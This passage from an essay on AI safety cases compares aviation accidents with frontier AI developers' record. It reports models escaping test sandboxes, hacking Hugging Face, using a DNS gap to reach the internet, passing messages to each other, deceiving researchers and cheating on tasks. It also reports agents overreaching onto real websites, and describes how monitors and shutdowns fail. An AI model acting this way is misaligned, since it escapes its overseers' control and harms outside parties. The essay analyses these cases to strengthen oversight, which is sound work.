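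The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes him blaming a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, he compared the work to archaeology because staff dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, when they should have been looking for ways in which it was not.

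BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ supported the safety case without checking it properly. The process still included a hazard log, a customer who reviewed the work and an independent adviser, so anyone who checked only that each step had taken place would have found no problem.

Evidence that a company completed a process is much more useful if the process could have produced an unwelcome result. A reviewer could ask which unexpected hazards the work uncovered and what the company changed as a result. If an AI developer's safety reviews have never delayed or altered a release, its models may all have been safe, or the reviewers may have assumed they were from the start.

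Haddon-Cave said in a speech to the oil industry that the government had accepted nearly all of his 84 recommendations (Judiciary of England and Wales, *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*). He wanted shorter documents, written by people who know the aircraft, and proposed calling them "risk cases". In December 2009 the defence secretary announced a new military aviation authority (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009).

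The new authority's rules made named officers, called duty holders, personally accountable for the risk to life from flying. Duty holders serve at three levels, from base commander to head of the service. They must keep the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. If they can't, they must stop the flying or take the problem to the next level. Before the reform, responsibility was spread across so many teams that it was hard to tell who should have stopped the Nimrod from flying.

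In 2014 the RAF grounded its air cadets' gliders because of doubts about their airworthiness, and many didn't fly again for years. This shows that the RAF could stop an activity for a long time, although grounding gliders is much easier than grounding an aircraft that troops depend on. A duty holder still relies on other people's reports. The reform does give a safety case writer some help, because a claim about a named officer with a defined power is easier to check than a claim about "the organisation".

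### The 737 MAX: approval by the company's own staff

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A US congressional committee, a panel of international regulators and the Department of Transportation's inspector general all examined how the aircraft had been approved.

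Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but the FAA staff who assessed the aircraft did not know the full extent of the change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a false activation within about four seconds. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. The congressional committee found that Boeing had not shared this test result with the FAA. British nuclear regulators normally want 30 minutes before anyone has to act, so they would probably have questioned the four-second assumption.

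Boeing was under commercial pressure to avoid simulator training for MAX pilots. It was trying to catch up with a new Airbus, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed the training. A full description of MCAS might have led the FAA to require it. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that set the training requirements.

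In a 2016 company survey of Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA, 39% of respondents reported potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey was better evidence about the approval process than the signed approvals were, because a signature doesn't show whether the employee was under pressure or free to refuse.

In a 2015 settlement over alleged quality and certification lapses, Boeing agreed to follow its own safety management system (SMS) manual, according to the NTSB. The MAX won approval more than a year later.

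In 2020, after two fatal crashes, Congress made it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with employees who act for the FAA, and required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel reported in 2024 that senior managers and other staff viewed that culture differently. Some of the people it interviewed still doubted that they could report problems without retaliation, a concern also found in the 2016 survey.

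A safety case that cites internal sign-offs needs to show how free the reviewers were to refuse. A record of refusals that management accepted would help, as would an anonymous survey run by someone outside the company.

### Alaska Airlines 1282: the record that nobody wrote

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Boeing 737 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. Four bolts should have stopped it from sliding upwards, but all four were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

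NTSB investigators traced the problem to September 2023, when inspectors in Renton found five damaged rivets next to the plug. A supplier's mechanic recorded replacing them, but a Boeing inspector found he had only painted over them. Somebody had to open the plug and take out the bolts to reach the rivets. Boeing's procedure required a "removal record" for this work, which would have listed the steps for putting the bolts back and triggered an inspection afterwards. A message in the factory's tracking system on 17 September reminded staff to write the record before starting the work.

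Somebody opened the plug the next day without writing the removal record. The only member of the door team with experience of the job was on leave. On the evening of 19 September, when nobody from the door team was on shift, somebody closed the plug without the bolts. The following day an inspector signed off the rivet work. She checked that the listed steps had signatures, as her task required, and did not look at the aircraft. The list did not mention the bolts because there was no removal record.

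After the accident, a search of Boeing's records found 62 occasions since 2018 when staff had opened or removed a door plug, all with a removal record. The search could find only openings that someone had documented, so it missed the one involved in the accident, and an auditor could have mistaken the result for perfect adherence. An auditor could make the same mistake with an AI developer's log of safety incidents if staff create an entry only when they follow the procedure. To find the missing entries, the auditor would need an independent source, such as server logs that show every time someone switched off a filter.

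Inspections of the bolts provided that kind of independent check. The FAA grounded similar aircraft until operators had examined their door plugs, and the bolts were in place on all of those inspected. Missing bolts therefore seem to have been rare, regardless of how well the work was documented.

Boeing had many other signs that the procedure wasn't working. It was more than 50 pages long and contained more exceptions than directions about when to write a record. Boeing revised it substantially 11 times in ten years. It featured in 16 regulatory compliance issues between 2018 and 2023, and employees filed 35 internal reports about it between January 2019 and April 2024. Boeing responded with alerts, training and further revisions, and the FAA accepted each correction.

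The FAA missed the pattern in its own checks. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors carried out 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations, none of which mentioned this instruction. The agency also normally destroyed its enforcement records after five years, which made a ten-year problem hard to see.

Boeing had run a voluntary safety management system (SMS) since 2021, with all four components on paper. It had started a risk assessment of the removal procedure in June 2023, three months before the bolts went missing, but had not finished it. None of the 15 production workers, inspectors and managers whom NTSB investigators asked could explain what an SMS was. The FAA had accepted the system, but none of the FAA inspectors interviewed had audited it or been trained to do so.

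NTSB investigators mostly blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight. This seems fair, because repeated violations of a rule this hard to use are evidence about the rule as well as the workers. The investigators couldn't establish whether pressure or a poor safety culture had also contributed. They had planned to survey the workforce, but after a seven-week strike they decided that the answers would no longer reflect conditions in 2023.

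Boeing and its supplier have since designed extra fittings for the plug. These would hold it in place even without the bolts, and the interior wall panels wouldn't fit until somebody had engaged the fittings. The bolts would also hang from cords when removed, so a mechanic could see they were out. Boeing expected to start installing the new parts during 2026, once the FAA had certified them.

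## What does the record of frontier AI developers show?

No AI developer publishes anything like aviation's records of ordinary flights. Public evidence on whether developers follow their procedures comes from company announcements, press reports that often rely on unnamed staff, and incidents that outsiders happened to find. The record includes a cancelled release and two pauses in training, as well as many lapses. Most of the record involves OpenAI, partly because the company has published so much about its own failures.

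### Doubts before a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their anger and impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI explained that the update had done well in automated tests and that people in a small trial had liked it, but that some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it had to weigh the testers' concerns against the good test and trial results. It launched the update, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

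The warning reached the people making the decision, unlike the engineers' objection to the Challenger launch. But in both cases, the doubters' lack of hard data was treated as a reason to go ahead. OpenAI has since said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch even if the only evidence is qualitative.

OpenAI acted quickly once users complained. It began restoring the previous version three days after the launch, far sooner than the one month Clymer and colleagues allow in their misuse case. However, a developer gives up little by restoring an old version, and ChatGPT stayed available throughout.

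OpenAI made a more expensive decision in September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which cites an article in The Wall Street Journal.

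This is probably the best public example of a developer stopping a release because of safety test results. The decision set OpenAI back, but only to a limited extent, since it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It's unclear whether OpenAI had set the standard for release in advance or decided after seeing the results.

OpenAI's 2026 decision on GPT-6.1 doesn't show that it has learned to handle the situation it faced with GPT-4o in 2025. The tests of GPT-4o looked good but a few people were uneasy, which is harder for an organisation to handle than the bad test result it got for GPT-6.1.

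Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Leaders can therefore reject the group's advice and still be following the procedure. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how often they reject it. By comparison, a British nuclear company has to notify its regulator before rejecting its safety committee's advice.

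In at least one case, a company skipped a safety approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the tests from reports that the chatbot was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop the wider release.

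### Two pauses in training

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test of their hacking ability. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure the full risk, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

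The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions through an internal service for downloading software packages. They left files there for each other to read and used it to get online. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

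OpenAI then stopped its frontier models from running in any research job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It let each type of work resume once that work was secure enough. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

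The Hugging Face incident was only one of the reasons OpenAI slowed down. On 7 August the company had decided that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Its Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards for a model at that level during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI therefore slowed down at a time when its own written policy called for more protection. It said the work had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

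Anthropic did not pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. That may be true, but a company that never intended to pause could make the same argument.

An incident tested OpenAI's new procedures within five weeks. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. It used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot reported that the automatic shutdown then failed, and that the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

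The alert came well within OpenAI's 30-minute target. The further 30-minute limit for dealing with critical alerts seems likely to have applied, because the model got online from a closed environment. If it did, the response was about two hours late. The failed shutdown doesn't fully explain the delay, because somebody had already seen the alert and could presumably have stopped the run sooner.

This is much better evidence than a written policy because it shows which step failed and for how long. It also fits the earlier example of a five-step response, which can still fail at the end even when detection is good.

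OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It added two independent layers of blocking and abandoned that model's training run, planning to start a new one with better alignment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the controls that now apply to a model at each stage:

| Stage | Where the model runs | Main protections |
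|---|---|---|
| Research | In an isolated environment, with no internet access during training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | In staff's everyday work, with access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages | Alignment, filters against misuse, and monitoring |
| External deployment | With customers | Alignment, filters, and investigation of suspicious users afterwards |

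A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. OpenAI says it may halt training or postpone a release if the evidence is not good enough.

The document also describes a fix for the failure in September. A central system called the Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The stop happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a shutdown function in their program. If the Control Room breaks down, output from frontier research models stops too. This makes the last step of the response far more reliable. But for many alerts, a person still has to decide to give the order, and the 35 seconds don't include that time. The exception is when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, in which case the work is supposed to stop automatically.

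OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Its guidelines cover operational practices and incident investigation as well as technical safeguards, so they include some of what most published sketches leave out. They are still guidelines, though, and OpenAI describes them as early.

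The two pauses are evidence that a frontier developer will stop expensive work. They are weaker evidence that developers will keep the promises in the safety case sketches, which mostly concern withdrawing a product. OpenAI stopped training and testing, but its customers kept their access. By Gangwar's account, it even launched two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the first week of the September pause. Both pauses also came after models had broken out, when outside scrutiny was strong or likely to follow. A developer might find it much harder to stop on the basis of a forecast, before anything had gone wrong.

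### People and programs that got in

There are few verified cases of people getting unauthorised access to developers' secrets. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. The breach happened in early 2023, and the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

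In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. Ding had begun uploading files to a personal account in 2022, and prosecutors said he avoided detection by pasting the contents into a notes app on his work laptop and converting them to PDFs. Google found out only in late 2023. Safety cases that consider only outside attackers, as the misuse case does when it discusses who might remove the safeguards, would not cover an insider like Ding.

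Neither case is known to have involved model weights. This is mildly reassuring, but a thief who copied weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might too.

By 2026, AI systems were causing more of the known breaches than people were. The attack on Hugging Face involved compromised accounts across four services, according to TechSpot. Separately, an OpenAI model published a researcher's access token in a public code repository while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. Other OpenAI agents used keys that developers had left online to get data from the US Census Bureau. Anthropic admitted that its agents escaped from a test environment and hacked three organisations. Meta also disclosed that its models had accessed real organisations during tests, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports.

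These breaches show that the controls were inadequate, but most of them don't show that staff broke a rule. The agents could have left messages in the software package service even if everyone at OpenAI followed the instructions for it. Anthropic more clearly failed to follow its own procedures when it left its bioweapon filters off for some contractors for eleven months. No intruder was involved, and nobody needed extra access to turn the filters back on.

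### What the monitors covered

METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when an outside test of its monitoring began. OpenAI replied that it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. In an August statement, OpenAI had given a somewhat different account. It said frontier reinforcement learning runs were one of the two main areas its earlier monitoring had focused on, but admitted that the monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

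The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters for a safety case. "We monitor our models during training" could be an honest description of a company's policy even if most of the training went unmonitored. To check the claim, a reader would need to know what share of runs the monitors covered in a particular week.

Coverage has grown since then. By November, OpenAI said that it was monitoring all use of frontier models in research and all internal use involving tools. OpenAI has also tested a new monitoring system by replaying situations in which an internal model had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines assigned to the employee it was working for and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into colleagues' machines, with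 no good reason for either. Replaying old incidents is a sensible check, but a monitor designed by engineers who have studied those incidents will probably do better on them than on new ones.

Developers can also damage a monitor without meaning to. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. If training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to hide them. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company had designed its training to minimise this risk (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the chain of thought of some later released models, according to Traders Union's *OpenAI discloses accidental chain of thought grading affecting released AI models*. OpenAI said the extent was limited. It found the error itself and published an analysis, but only after the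 models were in use. Anthropic's safety case sketches assume that nobody will make this kind of mistake.

The record contains almost nothing about how vigilant individual reviewers are. No developer seems to publish how many serious alerts its staff miss, or whether they miss more after a month of false alarms. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states more broadly that recent progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks, especially during development. If a company has to rebuild its monitoring every few months, a measurement of its reviewers' vigilance may soon be out of date.

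### Deadlines, documents and changed promises

In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late. It also admitted that it had been unclear about how to record changes to some planned tests, and that some evaluations had left out standard techniques that might have brought out slightly more of a model's ability. Anthropic concluded that none of this had posed more than a minimal risk. The missing techniques are more important than the missed deadline, because a test that underestimates a model could lead the company to apply weaker safeguards than its own policy requires.

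Anthropic has also followed its policy when doing so was inconvenient. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against the model being stolen or helping with weapons. It had not established that the model needed these protections, but said it could no longer rule this out. Eight days before the launch, however, it had amended the policy so that the stricter security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. An auditor who compared the launch with the amended policy would have found full compliance.

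Reports about shortened testing mostly concern OpenAI. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week to meet a launch date. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had days to examine new models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI denied cutting corners and said automation had made its tests more efficient.

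Both sides could be right, since automated tests do save time. Both articles relied heavily on unnamed people. Shorter testing breaks a procedure only if the procedure specifies a minimum, so a company that never promises a testing period can shorten it as much as it likes without a recorded lapse.

Late documentation is easier to verify because anyone can compare the dates. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, in what it called an experimental release. About three weeks later, it published the model's first model card, a summary of its tests and limitations. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool to paying customers in early February 2025 and published the safety documentation late that month. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that xAI released Grok 4 that July without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

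When a developer publishes a model card late, outsiders have no chance to object before people start using the model, though the delay doesn't show that the developer skipped the tests. Publishing the card on time is also one of the easiest promises to keep, so a developer that fails to do it gives readers some reason to doubt that it will keep harder ones.

Revisions to the frameworks are harder to judge. xAI's draft framework included specific limits for dangerous capabilities, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. Grok 4, released a month earlier, had exceeded the draft's limits in tests of hacking ability. The 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it meets conditions such as publicly disclosing that it has done so. In February 2026 TIME reported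 that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate.

Anthropic argued that stopping alone would achieve little if its competitors carried on. This is a serious argument, and Anthropic may be right about the effect on overall risk. But the argument was as easy to foresee in 2023, when the company made the promise, as in 2026. A safety case that relied on the promise would have lost its support at about the time the models became capable enough for the promise to matter.

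OpenAI is rewriting its framework too. According to Axios, much of the current version dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Some of the new rules will probably be stricter, as the changes after July were. Since some revisions loosen the rules and others tighten them, a reader has to compare versions to know what a developer has promised.

### Scores for the written commitments

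In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% for a moderately detailed commitment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Vague wording, such as "we may consider" pausing, scores lower than a firm commitment.

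The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. One group, risk treatment, covers safeguards and monitoring. Another, risk governance, covers decision-making, internal challenge, audits, board oversight, transparency and risk culture. The table shows the results for some of the best-known developers. The "peer ceiling" is the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion.

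| Company | Overall | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 54% | 75% |

The gap between the median and the peer ceiling is widest in governance, which includes risk culture. The safety case sketches lack this kind of organisational evidence, and the gap suggests that most companies could commit to much more in this area by copying each other. For example, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, though Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. The frameworks often leave it unclear who makes the final decision to pause or who could veto a release.

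After one SaferAI researcher made the first assessment, at least two others reviewed every score, and they published their reasons for all 780 scores. The results still depend on judgement. Google DeepMind scores slightly below Meta in SaferAI's rating, but AI Lab Watch, which also counts research and model documentation, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

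Its researchers assessed only what companies had written. They accept that a company could score well while breaking detailed promises, or badly despite strong habits if its documents were brief. The record since then gives some support to this warning, because Anthropic, which had the highest score for governance, left filters off for eleven months. The scores are a reasonable guide to how much a company has promised, and therefore to how much an outsider could check, but they don't predict whether it will keep those promises.

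### Why open companies can look worse

Outsiders learn about a lapse only if someone notices it and makes it public. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers themselves. Existing reporting rules did not reliably reveal them. California officials said that even the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

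OpenAI's agents wrote about 17,000 posts on an old German wiki for software developers, which had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings in September 2026. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Without that history, the public might never have found out.

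Eleven days after acknowledging this, OpenAI published rules for disclosing such behaviour and six reports on incidents from the previous six months (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new internal process for raising safety issues. Any employee can now propose that the company disclose an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree. A monthly count of OpenAI's published incidents would show a jump in September, probably in good part because of the new rules.

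Some delays continued under the new rules. In June an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website with health statistics, and the authorities did not hear about it until September. In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, which was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form, had found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that this happened in both May and August, and that Anthropic told the government about it. Anthropic was right to report it, but since the behaviour recurred after three months, either nobody noticed it in May or whatever the company did about it did not prevent a repeat.

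A count of published incidents can be misleading. Suppose two developers each have 10,000 occasions in a year when a procedure requires somebody to act. The first fails 40 times, finds every failure and publishes them all. The second fails 200 times, notices ten of the failures and publishes two. The first developer would have twenty times as many published failures, although it failed only a fifth as often.

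No developer publishes how often its procedures were due to be followed. The public knows that one alert at OpenAI in September led to a shutdown about two and a half hours later, but not whether staff had dealt with 500 other alerts on time since August or only three. Reports of developers following their procedures have the same gap, because a company has much more reason to announce that it cancelled a release for safety than that managers overruled an objection and nothing bad happened.

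Public information is scarcest about models that a company uses only internally. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) acknowledge a significant lack of information about how developers manage such models, and they found no public evidence either way on whether companies apply them with little scrutiny. More information has come out since then, mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic. Other developers may have fewer reported incidents because their staff follow procedures better, because they run fewer risky tests, or because they look less hard and publish less. xAI, which scored 5% for its commitments on safeguards and monitoring, has also made fewer written commitments that it could be found to have broken.

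## What would a supported argument look like, and who could check it?

In the misuse case by Clymer and colleagues, claim C2.1 is that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within one month, and the only evidence for it is the developer's own policies. To support the claim, a writer would first have to reword it so that an outsider could tell whether the developer had kept its promise. Suppose a developer's red team updates its risk forecast every Monday. The claim could then be that if a forecast shows the risk crossing the threshold, the developer will, within 30 days of that forecast, either bring the forecast risk back below the threshold or restrict access to its assistant. The deadline runs from the date on the forecast, so a manager can't extend it by being slow to agree that there is a problem.

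### Six claims under the promise

To support the 30-day promise, the writer would need at least six smaller claims, all of which have to be true:

| Claim | Evidence a reviewer could accept | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger has a clear definition | Written criteria; a trial in which two teams classify the same old cases separately | Staff delay or soften a forecast to avoid starting the clock |
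| Someone with authority is available | Names of the decision-maker and deputies; duty rosters and staffing figures, including launch weeks | The people on the roster lack the permissions or the time to act |
| Staff have practised the action | Timed, unannounced drills that end in a real restriction for some accounts | Staff recognise a drill and behave better than usual |
| The developer knows its success rate | Results of every drill and every real trigger, with times from server logs | Too few trials, or failed ones missing from the count |
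| Commercial pressure cannot quietly override the decision | Decision logs, pay terms, past decisions that cost the company money | Executives discourage staff from raising the question, so the log stays empty |
| Somebody notices a failure, and a fallback takes over | Near-miss records; tests of an automatic restriction | The fallback depends on the same people or systems that have just failed |

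The trigger needs testing because a standard can loosen without anyone rewriting it, as happened at NASA. The developer could give 40 old jailbreak reports to its current team and to two engineers who have seen only the original criteria. If the engineers decide that nine of the reports meet the trigger and the team decides that only four do, the team's standard has probably loosened.

Staffing data are most useful when they cover the worst weeks, because a response team can average six people over a year and still have only two in the week of a launch. A reviewer could also ask a deputy to log in on a Sunday and show that the command to restrict access works from that account. This takes a few minutes and could reveal a missing permission that wouldn't appear on an organisation chart.

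A near-miss record would include a correction that the developer finished on day 28, or a forecast that sat unread for a week before anyone started counting the days. If a team has handled real forecasts for a year and its record is empty, near misses probably happened and went unreported.

Even if all six claims are true now, management can later change the 30-day rule. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a safety case explain which observations would make it invalid. Here, those should include any change to the rule and any missed deadline. After either one, the claim would lapse until someone had reviewed it.

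### What drills can prove

In a useful drill, hardly anyone knows the problem isn't real. The red team's leader adds an invented jailbreak to the Monday forecast. Staff then have to work out what to do, find the person with authority and restrict access for a small share of real accounts. The times come from server logs, so nobody has to rely on staff to record their own delays.

If the response fails with probability *p*, then *n* independent drills all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

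(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. A year of successful monthly drills gives an upper bound of about 22% (the approximation is slightly too high for small *n* and gives 25%). A year of successful weekly drills gives about 6%. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, the developer needs 299 successes in a row, which would take almost 25 years at one drill a month. If one drill fails, the developer needs 473 drills in total.

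A developer can test the quick steps more often. It could page the person on duty at a random time each day, which would give 299 pages in ten months. But if the response has five steps, each has to fail less than 0.2% of the time to guarantee a total below 1%, and showing that takes about 1,500 successful tests of each step. The tests also have to be independent. Three hundred drills with the same shift and the same manager provide much less information than 300 independent ones, and drills from before a reorganisation tested the old team rather than the current one.

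So drills can't support the very low failure rates that some safety cases need. They can rule out a response that fails half the time, since such a response would be unlikely to succeed five times in a row. They are also good for finding faults, such as a deputy's expired password, which the developer can fix the same day.

### Why drills miss commercial pressure

A drill that restricts 1% of accounts for an hour costs a company almost nothing, so executives who would refuse to restrict the whole product in a profitable quarter have no reason to refuse the drill. A reader who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the executives would refuse when it mattered should still think so after 299 successful drills, because the company would have passed them either way.

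Real decisions that cost money are better evidence. Suppose the developer has had three genuine occasions to restrict a smaller product at a loss, and did so each time. Suppose also that executives who would refuse in the big case would have agreed to each of these smaller restrictions only half the time. The reader's estimate of the chance of refusal should then fall from 10% to

0.1 × 0.5³ / (0.1 × 0.5³ + 0.9) = 1.4%

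If such executives would have agreed to the smaller restrictions 90% of the time, the estimate falls only to 7.5%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much the company gave up in its earlier decisions. OpenAI's cancelled release and paused training are evidence of this kind, although customers kept their access to existing products. The earlier shutdown example required about 99% confidence that the company would follow its policy, so even the more favourable calculation falls slightly short of that.

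The word "quietly" makes the claim about commercial pressure more modest and much easier to support. Nobody can prove that a chief executive will never overrule the response team, but a developer can make it hard for them to do so without leaving a record. For example, the restriction could take effect on day 30 unless the chief executive signs a waiver giving reasons, with copies sent to the board and an outside reviewer the same day. A disclosed waiver would still leave the dangerous assistant running, so the safety case has to specify who could stop it then.

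Executives could get around this rule by making clear that they don't want to see a forecast that would start the clock. The decision log would then contain no waivers, just like the log at a company with no problems. An anonymous survey of the forecasters, run by an outsider, is probably the best way to tell the two companies apart. A reviewer could also check whether the forecasters' bonuses depend on how many people use the assistant.

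### Relying less on people

A developer can also redesign its response so that less depends on what people decide. Automatic halts help most when management itself is the problem. In the shutdown example, the risk was 11.8% with a 10% chance that the company would never follow its policy. Suppose the developer adds a mechanism that stops the systems after a random half of all catches, whatever management wants. To two decimal places, the risk in the bad case falls from 100% to 3.85%, and the total falls to

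0.9 × 1.96% + 0.1 × 3.85% = 2.15%

Even a halting mechanism that worked after only one catch in ten would reduce the total to 3.4%, a much larger improvement than the developer got from a better monitor. The improvement is larger because the mechanism can still work when people fail to act.

The calculation assumes that the same executives leave the automatic halt switched on and don't restart the systems an hour later. If executives who would ignore the policy have a 50% chance of also disabling the halt, the total rises to about 7%. It is at least easy to check whether anyone has disabled a halt, since a server can record every change to its settings. An automatic halt also needs regular testing, because OpenAI's failed when it was needed in September 2026.

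False alarms limit how much a developer can automate. If a monitor wrongly flags one conversation in 100,000 and the assistant has ten million conversations a day, a rule that shut down the whole product after each flag would do so about 100 times a day, and staff would soon disable the rule. Automation therefore works better for narrow actions, such as blocking one account. It also works well for deadlines, where the program only has to check whether 30 days have passed and whether the latest forecast is below the threshold, though somebody still has to produce an honest forecast.

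Two-person approval can help or harm, depending on what the two people have to approve. Suppose each of two managers would agree to restrict the product 90% of the time when they should. If their decisions are independent, the restriction happens 81% of the time when both must agree and 99% of the time when either can order it alone. The developer should therefore let one person stop the assistant but require two to grant a waiver or restart it. Suppose each manager would wrongly sign a waiver 10% of the time. Both would do so 1% of the time if they decide independently, and 5.5% of the time under the "high dependence" grade from nuclear reliability methods, which could easily apply to two managers with the same boss.

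A wider time margin makes slow responses less dangerous. With a median correction time of one month and the larger spread used earlier (σ = 1), 13.6% of corrections take more than three months and 3.7% take more than six. A developer could gain this time by first offering the assistant to a limited group of customers, since fewer users would mean fewer attempts at misuse and a slower rise in risk. But if there is a 10% chance that the correction never comes, doubling the margin from three months to six only lowers the chance of missing the deadline from 22.2% to 13.3%. A company might also use up the extra time, as Rasmussen warned.

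For the 30-day promise, the best combination is probably an automatic deadline, one person who can act sooner, and two people in different parts of the company who must both sign any waiver. The developer would still need evidence about the forecasters and about anyone who can change the program, but it would rely much less on executives choosing to lose money.

### Objections to this kind of evidence

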